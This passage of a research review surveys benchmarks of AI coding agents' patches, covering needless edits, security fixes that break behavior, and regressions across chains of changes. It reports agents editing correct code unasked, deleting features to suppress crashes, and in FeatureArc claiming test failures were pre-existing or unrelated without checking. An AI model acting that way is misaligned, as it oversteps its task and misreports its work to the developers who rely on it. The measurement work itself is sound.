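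It may be easier to ask for a smaller patch in the first place. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit fell from about 19.5% of a function to 13.1%, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that systems explicitly instructed to write small patches produced patches as large as those from systems without such instructions, but the systems they compared also differed in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues' result is better evidence because they ran the same models with and without the request, although it covers only single functions.

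### Tasks with nothing to fix

If the code is already correct, every code edit is unneeded, so no oracle is required to identify the unneeded ones. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build FixedBench in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and gave agents the original issue as if it were still open. This happens in real projects when a bug report is out of date. The agent may add tests or documentation but should not change the program itself.

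The five models changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project's history showed the fix as the latest commit. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to classify Claude Sonnet 4.6's behavior. When Sonnet made needless edits, it changed code unrelated to the reported bug in 87.1% of cases, often to fix a similar problem. In about a quarter of those cases, it had already identified the bug as fixed.

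FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure, including one that makes no difference or improves the program, so these rates are not regression rates. Rerunning the project's tests on the edited code would show how many of the edits broke something.

Newer models also make unnecessary edits, at least when a prompt encourages it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked three models, including Claude Fable 5.1, to review pull requests and fix any problems the changes introduced. The models usually edited the code even in the five pull requests that had no defects. Five is a very small sample, though, and Wynter's company sells a tool that the study presents as a remedy.

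Instructions had a large effect on how often agents made needless edits on FixedBench. Telling agents to edit the code raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 mini made needless edits from 39.5% to 63.5%. Telling them to reproduce the bug before fixing it did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The most effective prompt told agents to reproduce the bug and, if it was no longer there, to report that and change nothing. This prompt did not reduce the number of ordinary SWE-bench tasks they resolved.

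This prompt has a side effect. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model's incorrect fix was already in place, so the agent did need to change the code. The table shows how often agents edited the program in each situation:

| Model and prompt | Correct fix in place: edited needlessly | Incorrect fix in place: edited, as needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue text only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
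| Sonnet 4.6, told it may change nothing | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue text only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may change nothing | 11.5% | 6.4% |

With the new prompt, agents made fewer needless edits but also left more broken code unfixed. With either prompt, they edited correct code at least as often as incorrect code. The 150 tasks are probably harder than average, because the weaker model had failed on all of them, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Still, the prompt seems to make agents more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling whether an edit is needed.

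## Security fixes judged on both the vulnerability and the application's behavior

A security fix must stop the attack and leave legitimate use unchanged. This requirement removes much of the doubt about what counts as correct behavior, which ordinary issues often leave open. It also lets researchers count the patches that remove a vulnerability but break the application.

Suppose the calendar program imports event files that other people send. It reserves space for titles of up to 200 characters but never checks the length, so a longer title overwrites other data in memory. Someone reports the flaw with a sample file whose title has 5,000 characters. Four patches are possible:

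| Patch | Reported file (5,000 characters) | Another bad file (300) | Ordinary file (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every file | blocked | blocked | rejected |
| Reject titles over 1,000 characters | blocked | still overwrites memory | imported |
| Reject titles over 100 characters | blocked | blocked | rejected |
| Reject titles over 200 characters | blocked | blocked | imported |

A test that only replays the reported file accepts all four patches, although only the last is correct. The first patch stops the attack by making the import feature useless, and the third breaks the feature for people who write long titles, so both cause collateral regressions. The second patch is a partial fix.

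### Six vulnerabilities and 6,080 patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) applies both parts of the rule. The company had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write patches for six vulnerabilities in well-known software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models probably had not seen the fixes in training.

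Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability: 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working, from a single attempt to free exploration of the code. That makes 6,480 patches. 1Password excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Outcome | Share | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability, behavior unchanged | 26.0% | about 1,580 |
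| Fixed the vulnerability, but wrongly changed behavior | 20.1% | about 1,220 |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% | about 3,280 |

Most of the last group failed to fix the vulnerability. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that 49.3% of patches left at least one exploit path open.

The second row contains the patches that failed only on behavior. Some changed how the program parsed expressions, and others rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. These patches make up 44% of those in the first two rows, so checking only whether the vulnerability was gone would have given a success rate of 46% instead of 26%.

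The 26% also includes prompts with deliberately wrong guidance about the cause or the fix. The rate was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The 31% is more relevant to a team that has already diagnosed its bug.

### How reliable the grades are

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, two language models judged whether each patch had changed the program's behavior, using the project's own fix as the baseline. One was the model that had written the patch, grading it in a fresh session, and the other was the other model in the study. The published figures average the two grades.

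These automated grades are often wrong. They matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, according to a figure in the paper that flyingpenguin's polemic *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) cites. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, so the 26% is not necessarily off by a third.

The graders made one error because the Linux fix they used as a baseline contained a small mistake that creates a new vulnerability. The kernel's maintainers corrected it one commit later. Mierczuk and colleagues found the same mistake in 248 of the models' patches, of which the graders had caught 24. Adding the 224 patches the graders missed raises the paper's rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% (about 274 patches) to about 8%. For Chrome, the graders also accepted many patches that moved the vulnerability to another part of the code without removing it.

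The sample is another weakness. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, so the results do not apply to simple repairs. Trail of Bits (2026), a security consultancy, calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points for the average over the six vulnerabilities. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from roughly 3% to 49%. Writing a thousand patches for each vulnerability does not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only six vulnerabilities.

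1Password and Trail of Bits both have an interest in the outcome. 1Password used the study to launch a research unit. Trail of Bits runs a patching project with OpenAI, and the paper criticizes one of that project's patches. 1Password has since acknowledged that its default settings, cost limits and misleading prompts may have reduced the models' performance. It has also published all 6,480 patches so other researchers can regrade them.

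### PatchBench: running the program to check both parts

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs the patched programs instead of relying on a model's judgment. The benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 C or C++ projects and relies on sanitizers, tools that report an error when a running program misuses memory.

Let V be the vulnerable program, R the program with the reference fix and A the program with the agent's patch. A correct patch has to meet two conditions:

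- Security: on every input that triggers the reported memory error in V, A runs without a memory error.
- Behavior: on every input that R accepts, A runs without a memory error and gives the same output as R.

The security condition allows A either to reject a dangerous input or to process it safely. The behavior condition treats R's behavior as correct because a good fix sometimes has to change what V did.

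Shen and colleagues find test inputs by *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs. They spend ten minutes on variations of the reported crash and another ten exploring the program more broadly. They use inputs that crash V but not R to test security, and inputs that crash neither V nor R to test behavior. A patch must also pass every project test that R passes.

They also checked the reference fixes by hand. They dropped tasks whose official fix didn't address the cause and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes, which reduces the risk of a faulty baseline like the one for Linux.

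The published percentages make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure. Atlantis, in the third row, won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated security systems:

| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Passed both parts | Security only | Behavior only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 126 | 48 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 121 | 40 | 24 | 28 |
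| Atlantis | 196 | 103 | 48 | 39 | 23 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 94 | 36 | 44 | 39 |

Codex stopped the reported crash in 97% of the tasks but passed both the security and behavior checks in 59%. More of its patches failed on behavior alone (48) than on security alone (25). On average, the 11 agents passed the security checks in 65.9% of the tasks and passed everything in 45.3%, so about 31% of the patches that removed the vulnerability failed on behavior.

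Some of these failures are clearly collateral regressions. In nDPI, a library that analyzes network traffic, an agent called Buttercup prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections. A decade earlier, GenProg's patches had also suppressed bugs by deleting functionality.

Others are harder to classify. An agent may prevent the crash but leave the faulty calculation that caused it, so the program still gives wrong results on harmless inputs. Such a patch fails the comparison with R, even though the results may have been just as wrong before it. Shen and colleagues read 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that all 18 were bad fixes. Three rejected valid inputs, and the other 15 made the repair in the wrong place, which can leave old errors in the output or introduce new ones. Running V on the same inputs would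 show whether the errors were old or new.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports a different pattern in 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. Only 24.8% passed both parts, 51.4% failed both, and about 24% failed just one. One likely reason is that the study includes patches that don't compile, which cannot pass either part.

PatchBench's tasks are also harder than average. Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report and altered the surrounding code so that memorized fixes would not work. On an older benchmark without these changes, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' fixes.

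Even the two-part check lets some bad patches through. A manual review found that nine of the 126 Codex patches that had passed every check (7.1%) left part of the underlying fault in place. The share can be much higher with weaker checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes an earlier test of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 63 vulnerabilities, in which manual review found that about 38% of the patches that passed all the automated checks were wrong.

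### Developers' first fixes, and agents' patches after the merge

Developers get security fixes wrong too, but neither 1Password nor Shen and colleagues measured how often they do so on the same tasks. Trail of Bits engineers report vulnerabilities to consulting clients and then check the clients' repairs. Of 2,265 first fixes, 283 (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem, even though the developers knew the software, had detailed reports and expected a review. This figure covers only whether the vulnerability was fixed, so a repair that fixed it but broke a feature would not necessarily count as a failure.

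Trail of Bits also followed up on the patches that agents wrote under engineers' direction in its project with OpenAI. By mid-September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 of the pull requests and merged 126 of them. The company then searched about 33,500 later commits for fixes to problems the patches had caused. It found at least ten functional bugs, four bugs in build, test or release automation, and one performance bug, but no exploitable vulnerabilities.

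If each functional bug came from a different pull request, at least 8% of the merged pull requests broke something. The true share could be higher, because this search depends on later changes to the same files, so it can easily miss damage nobody has repaired yet.

One case from the project shows why a developer's fix is an imperfect baseline. An agent's patch for the web server freenginx left part of a memory bug unfixed and introduced a new crash. The maintainer rejected the patch and wrote a separate fix, which fixed the whole bug but introduced the same crash.

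### New vulnerabilities in patches for ordinary issues

A patch for an ordinary bug can pass every functional test and still open a security hole, because such tests rarely include hostile input. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, compared AI-generated patches for SWE-bench issues with the developers' fixes. A standalone language model introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers, and many of these followed patterns not found in the developers' code. Agents also introduced a significant number, particularly when they gave the model more autonomy.

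The ninefold ratio should not be applied to agents or to the models of late 2026. It also doesn't measure how common the vulnerabilities are, because nine times a low rate can still be low. As in METR's study, the comparison somewhat favors the developers because their patches had already passed review.

Sajadi and colleagues found vulnerabilities more often in patches that changed more files or contained more generated lines, and in patches for issues that lacked code snippets or a description of the expected behavior. A vague issue can therefore lead to an insecure patch as well as an incomplete one.

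The usual way to search thousands of patches for vulnerabilities is *static analysis*, in which a program looks for risky patterns in the code without running it. Comparing the warnings before and after a patch shows which are new. But many warnings are false alarms. For example, the analyzer may flag a database query built from text that no outsider can influence.

False alarms can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose a model's patches contain a real vulnerabilities per thousand and trigger f false alarms, while the developers' patches contain d and trigger g. Without manual review, the measured ratio is

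(a + f) / (d + g)

False alarms can make the measured ratio of vulnerabilities too low or too high. Suppose an analyzer correctly flags 9 vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 1 in the comparison patches, and raises one false alarm in each group. The measured ratio is 10 to 2, or 5, which understates the true ratio of 9. Longer patches give the analyzer more code to flag wrongly, which can inflate the ratio. If it correctly flags 2 vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 1 in the comparison patches, but raises 8 false alarms in the first group and 1 in the second, the measured ratio is again 5, although the true ratio is 2. Reviewing the warnings by hand corrects this, but it cannot recover vulnerabilities that the analyzer missed, such as a missing permission check that depends on the application's own rules.

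Running the program produces fewer false alarms. In PatchBench, an average of 4.3% of results failed the check for new memory errors on harmless inputs. The check misses other kinds of errors, as well as memory errors that the tested inputs don't trigger. The rate may also be different for ordinary bug fixes, because PatchBench's patches are for known vulnerabilities, where the agent already knows that security matters.

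## Regressions over a series of changes to the same code

A benchmark that grades one patch discards the code afterwards. In a real project, the next change builds on that code, and some damage appears only then. Suppose nobody notices the lost minus sign in the calendar program, and a user asks for a button that moves every reminder ten minutes earlier. An agent subtracts 10 from the reminder time, which is correct. But `minutes("-15")` now returns 15, so the button moves the reminder to 5 minutes after the event instead of 25 minutes before it. If the agent notices the wrong result, it might put a minus sign in front of the call. The reminders then work again, but anyone who later repairs `minutes` will break them.

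### Twenty requests in a row

Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon built BOBA-Bench to study series of changes to the same code, and described it in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* in November 2026. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 mostly small Python projects. Each chain follows a stretch of a project's history. A language model wrote the requests from tests the developers had added. The developers' own patches pass all the tests in every chain.

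The agent receives one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous one. After each submission, the benchmark runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, plus the project's original tests. It skips old tests that the developers' later changes made obsolete. The agent can run the tests in the repository and write its own, but it never learns the results of the hidden tests. The chain continues even if hidden tests fail.

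A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. A regression occurs when a test that passed before a submission fails after it, even if the agent repairs the damage later. These are the averages over eight attempts at each chain:

| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure along the way | Chains with at least one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
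| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the models completed 95% of the requests they received one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Much of this drop would be expected even if no request affected another, because an agent that succeeds at 95% of requests would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. The models did so about 40% of the time.

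The same arithmetic applies to regressions. In the first attempts, the models broke something in 1,403 of 55,545 graded requests, or 2.5%. If these regressions had occurred at random, about 40% of the chains would have had at least one. The actual share was 35%, because some chains had several. So even when few patches cause regressions, a third of projects can break within 20 changes.

The agent program made little difference to how often three of the four models broke something. The fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, caused a regression in 15 of 58 sampled chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36 with Codex CLI.

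### First failures, new failures and failing tests

BOBA-Bench gives several answers to how many failures are regressions, because the answer depends on which failures one counts. A *new failure* is a request after which one of its own tests fails or an older test breaks. Tests that were already failing beforehand do not count. The first new failure in a chain is the cleanest case, because everything worked until then:

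| What is counted | Total | With a regression |
|---|---|---|
| First failure in each chain | 1,645 | 731 (44.4%) |
| Later new failures | 3,142 | 672 (21.4%) |
| All new failures | 4,787 | 1,403 (29.3%) |
| All graded requests | 55,545 | 1,403 (2.5%) |

In another 18% of requests, nothing new failed but at least one older failure remained. Counting every request that ended with a failing test would give a total three times as high as counting only those with a new failure.

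A language model also sorted the new failures by cause. For every model in the study, regression was the most common cause of first failures, ahead of missing requirements, wrong logic and tests that seemed too strict. That ranking depends partly on how finely the other causes are divided, because in 55.6% of first failures the agent broke no old test and only failed to deliver the new behavior.

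In 38.5% of first failures, the new behavior worked and only older behavior broke. A benchmark that ran only the new request's tests would have accepted these submissions.

Most regressions broke the agent's own earlier work. Of the 1,329 failures classified as regressions, 1,251 involved breaking an old test. In 1,111 of these (89%), at least one broken test came from an earlier request in the same chain. In 126, only the project's original tests broke. Among first failures, the most recent earlier request whose tests broke was typically three requests back.

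Agents could run the project's original tests and repair what they had broken before submitting, but the tests for earlier requests stayed hidden, so this result does not show that agents are more careful with other people's code. In a normal project, the tests for a feature go into the repository with the feature. When Cuadron and Gupta added the tests for earlier requests to the repository, the success rate on the next request rose by four to five percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

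Some of the failures are also debatable. A second language model reran 1,733 suspicious or unexplained cases and attributed 795 of them, or 17% of all new failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. No human has reviewed the requests yet, so this share is uncertain.

### Two regressions in detail

Cleo is a library for writing command-line programs. In one chain of changes to it, request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function. One of them, `@app.argument`, had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly.

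Request 9 was for the three decorators to work together on one function. In its new conversation, the model looked through the project's history for older behavior to preserve. It found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. The rewritten decorators worked together, and all 41 visible tests of that part of the program passed. But `@app.argument` no longer created a command on its own. Two hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

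This change was not part of request 9, so it counts as a collateral regression. However, the request specified that the third decorator "finalizes registration", which a programmer could take to mean that the other two no longer register anything. Four other models made the same change on their first attempt, and five kept the old behavior.

The benchmark contributed to the other case. Lkml is a library that reads and writes LookML, a language for describing data. Request 2 was to remove a colon from part of the library's output, and Claude Fable 5 made the change correctly. The developers had updated two old tests to match, but BOBA-Bench kept the updated versions hidden, so the repository still contained the old versions, which required the colon.

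At request 4, which concerned a different function, the model ran the visible tests and these two failed. It confirmed that they had failed before its own edits, then put the colon back to make them pass, which undid its work from request 2. In a real project, the correct tests would probably have prevented the mistake. The model removed the colon again at request 7.

### What happens to a broken test

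Such repairs are uncommon. In the first attempts, 12,401 tests failed at some point, and 3,314 of them (27%) passed again later, usually within two requests. The share ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 5 to 33% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude Opus 5 looks much better when counting chains instead of tests. It fully repaired 30 of the 134 chains in which something had failed (22%), meaning that every test passed at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 36 of 123 (29%), and all ten models together repaired 360 of 1,697.

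Unrepaired mistakes also make later work harder. Requests that followed a failed one were harder than average, so Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same next requests on the developers' code as well:

| Model | Failed the next request on the developers' code | Failed it on its own code after a failed request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
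| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. The second column counts only failures of the next request's own tests, so old failures that remained do not add to it.

### Telling the agent that something is wrong

In a separate run, whenever hidden tests from the chain's requests failed after a submission, the agent received a message that external verification had failed, without the reason. It then had one chance to repair the code, in a fresh conversation, before the next request.

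This raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, 22 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol the least, about 1 point. But the average share of chains with at least one regression also rose, from 35% to 41%, with increases of 3 to 9 points for every model. Both rates can rise because completion depends only on the final code, while a regression counts even if the agent repairs it later.

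Each extra repair round adds more edits, and the agent starts it without the conversation in which it wrote the code. The false-alarm experiments suggest that this missing context makes regressions more likely. When agents received the message about work that was correct, they broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of these unnecessary repairs, compared with less than 2% when they could continue the original conversation.

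More specific feedback helps with repairs but does not make them safer. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the failures when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when it did not. The model also broke another test in 12.0% of the rounds when the tests were named, compared with 7.2% when they were not, probably because it changed more code.

The message can only be as reliable as the hidden tests behind it, and the study found no agent that could replace those tests. When the ten models reviewed finished implementations, seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong ones. The other three accepted fewer wrong ones but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

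### SWE-CI's score, in which repairs cancel damage

A benchmark of long-term work can hide regressions if it reports only the net number of passing tests. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of commits from 68 Python projects, with the commits in each pair an average of 233 days apart. The agents have up to 20 rounds to get from the earlier version to the later one. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

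The score for a round depends on how many of the later version's tests pass. Let n₀ be the number that pass at the start, N the number that pass in the developers' later version, and n the number that pass after the round. The *normalized change* is

a = (n − n₀) / (N − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

A score of 1 means that as many tests pass as in the developers' version, 0 means no net change, and −1 means that every test that passed at the start now fails. Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 120 in the developers' version:

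| Agent | Tests fixed | Tests broken | Tests passing | Normalized change | Free of regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 110 | 0.5 | no |
| B | 10 | 0 | 110 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 0 | 10 | 90 | −0.1 | no |

Agents A and B get the same score, although A has broken five functions that used to work. Users of those functions would probably prefer B's version. The score also penalizes agent C only lightly. A net gain of ten tests scores 0.5, but a net loss of ten scores only −0.1, because the formula divides losses by the 100 tests that passed at the start. Chen and colleagues chose this scaling so that all scores fall between −1 and 1.

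They combine the rounds into a weighted average called EvoScore:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₖ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), with k = N rounds

N is the number of rounds. If γ is 1, all rounds count equally, and a higher γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5 in three rounds, and another scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With γ = 1, the first agent leads by 0.58 to 0.50. With γ = 2, the second leads by 0.61 to 0.57, because the first agent's score fell in the last round. But the weighting cannot reveal damage in a round if repairs elsewhere in the code cancelled it out in that same round.

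The *zero-regression rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no passing test in any round. For most of the 20 models, it was below 0.25, meaning they broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5.

These rates are much lower than BOBA-Bench's, where even Kimi K3 avoided regressions in 57% of the chains. But SWE-CI's prompts prohibited both agents from running tests, the simplest way to notice a regression before submitting. The models were also older, and a round could include up to five requirements. We therefore can't infer much from the low rates about how agents would do if they could test their work.

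The zero-regression rate, like WideSWE's regression rates, should be read alongside a success rate. Agents that need more rounds have more chances to break something.

### FeatureArc's pure regression rate

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict these results. Its benchmark has 73 features from projects in four programming languages, and the agent builds each feature in 2 to 10 stages. Unlike in BOBA-Bench, the agent keeps the same conversation throughout. Hidden tests check each stage, and a final set checks the whole feature and the behavior that existed before it. The ten agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features.

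FeatureArc measures regressions in two ways:

- The *pure regression rate* starts with the runs in which the finished feature works, and gives the share in which some behavior that existed before the feature is broken. It was 3.3%.
- The *in-chain regression rate* starts with the runs in which the new behavior of every stage worked when the agent finished that stage, and gives the share in which the complete feature nevertheless fails its tests at the end. It was 7.3%.

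The calendar program's lost minus sign would count toward the first rate if "1h30" and the rest of the feature worked. If the agent added "1h30" in one stage and broke it in the next, that regression would count toward the second rate.

Both rates cover only runs in which the new feature worked, which makes them much lower than the share of all runs that broke older behavior. Of the 730 runs, 208 passed every test, and 7 had a working feature but failed tests of older behavior. The pure regression rate is therefore 7 of 215, or 3.3%. But tests of older behavior failed in 81 of all 730 runs (11.1%). In 74 of those 81, the feature did not work either, so the pure regression rate leaves out more than nine tenths of the runs in which older behavior broke.

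WideSWE's comparable figure, which also covers only work that delivers the requested behavior, was 3.1%. FeatureArc's features average only 3.6 stages. At BOBA-Bench's rate of 2.5% per request, about 9% of chains that long would have a regression. The results of FeatureArc and BOBA-Bench may therefore be closer than their headline figures suggest, although their tasks differ in size.

Unfinished work was a much bigger problem in FeatureArc. Agents delivered the new behavior in 70.2% of stages that followed a success but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues traced 72.9% of the failed later stages at least partly to an error from an earlier stage. Most of these errors were in behavior that had never worked, so they were not regressions.

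Agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages after a failure. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run ended in a failure, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. The agent had checked this claim by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 cases.

### Agents' code and developers' code as a starting point

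Agents might fail later tasks because the code they wrote earlier is hard to extend, even when it works. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 series of three tasks that they assembled from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Five agent programs with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

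Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The results depend almost entirely on whether the agent's earlier work was correct:

| Agent's code before the new task | Pairs | All tests pass afterwards, on developers' code | All tests pass afterwards, on agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
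| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because an agent that left an old failure unfixed could not pass everything. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in this group. In one case, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines and accidentally dropped the line endings. When the next task needed similar code, the agent copied the faulty method.

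Many of these inherited failures were not regressions. In 28% of them, the behavior had never existed because the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, names were missing or functions took the wrong arguments, which could mean either that the agent had broken the code or that its design differed from the developers'.

The runs on developers' code are better evidence about regressions, because all earlier tests passed at the start. In these runs, agents solved about 45.6% of the new tasks, but all tests passed in only 33.6%. They must therefore have broken something from an earlier task in roughly a quarter of the tasks they solved, far more than the 3% in WideSWE. The tasks may have made regressions more likely, since most of them extended or changed earlier behavior and the typical instruction was only 24 words long. Both models were also smaller versions,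 not the strongest available.

When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers'. BOBA-Bench produced nearly the same result. For this comparison, agents retried each request until their code passed, and the next request started from either their code or the developers'. Across eleven models, the difference in success ranged from 3.6 points in favor of the developers' code to 0.8 points in favor of the agents', and averaged about one point.

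Both comparisons cover only code that the agents got right, so they overrepresent easier projects. In BOBA-Bench, each model failed to produce any usable starting point for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects. If agents' code is especially hard to extend in difficult projects, this method would not show it.

Chen and colleagues found that all 20 models' solutions scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index, which penalizes complicated code. But a worse score does not establish that later tasks will fail. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and found none that clearly predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. They had only 36 such failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

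One of their examples shows how code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. CronTab is a class that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make it work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange` but has an equivalent called `range`. In simplified form, the two solutions were:

```python
# developers' patch: keep the old name available in the whole file
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
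    xrange = range

# agent's patch: replace the name only where the task needs it
for i in range(2, to_test):
```

Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when working from the developers' version, but when it worked from its own version, 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined.

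The agent's first patch had not broken anything that worked before, so no test at that point could have revealed a regression. It is also debatable whether the patch was at fault. The developers wrote the later code for their own version, where `xrange` was available. Someone extending the agent's version would probably have seen `range` in the file and used that instead. Such a conflict is realistic when people merge work written against different versions, but less so when one agent maintains the code alone.
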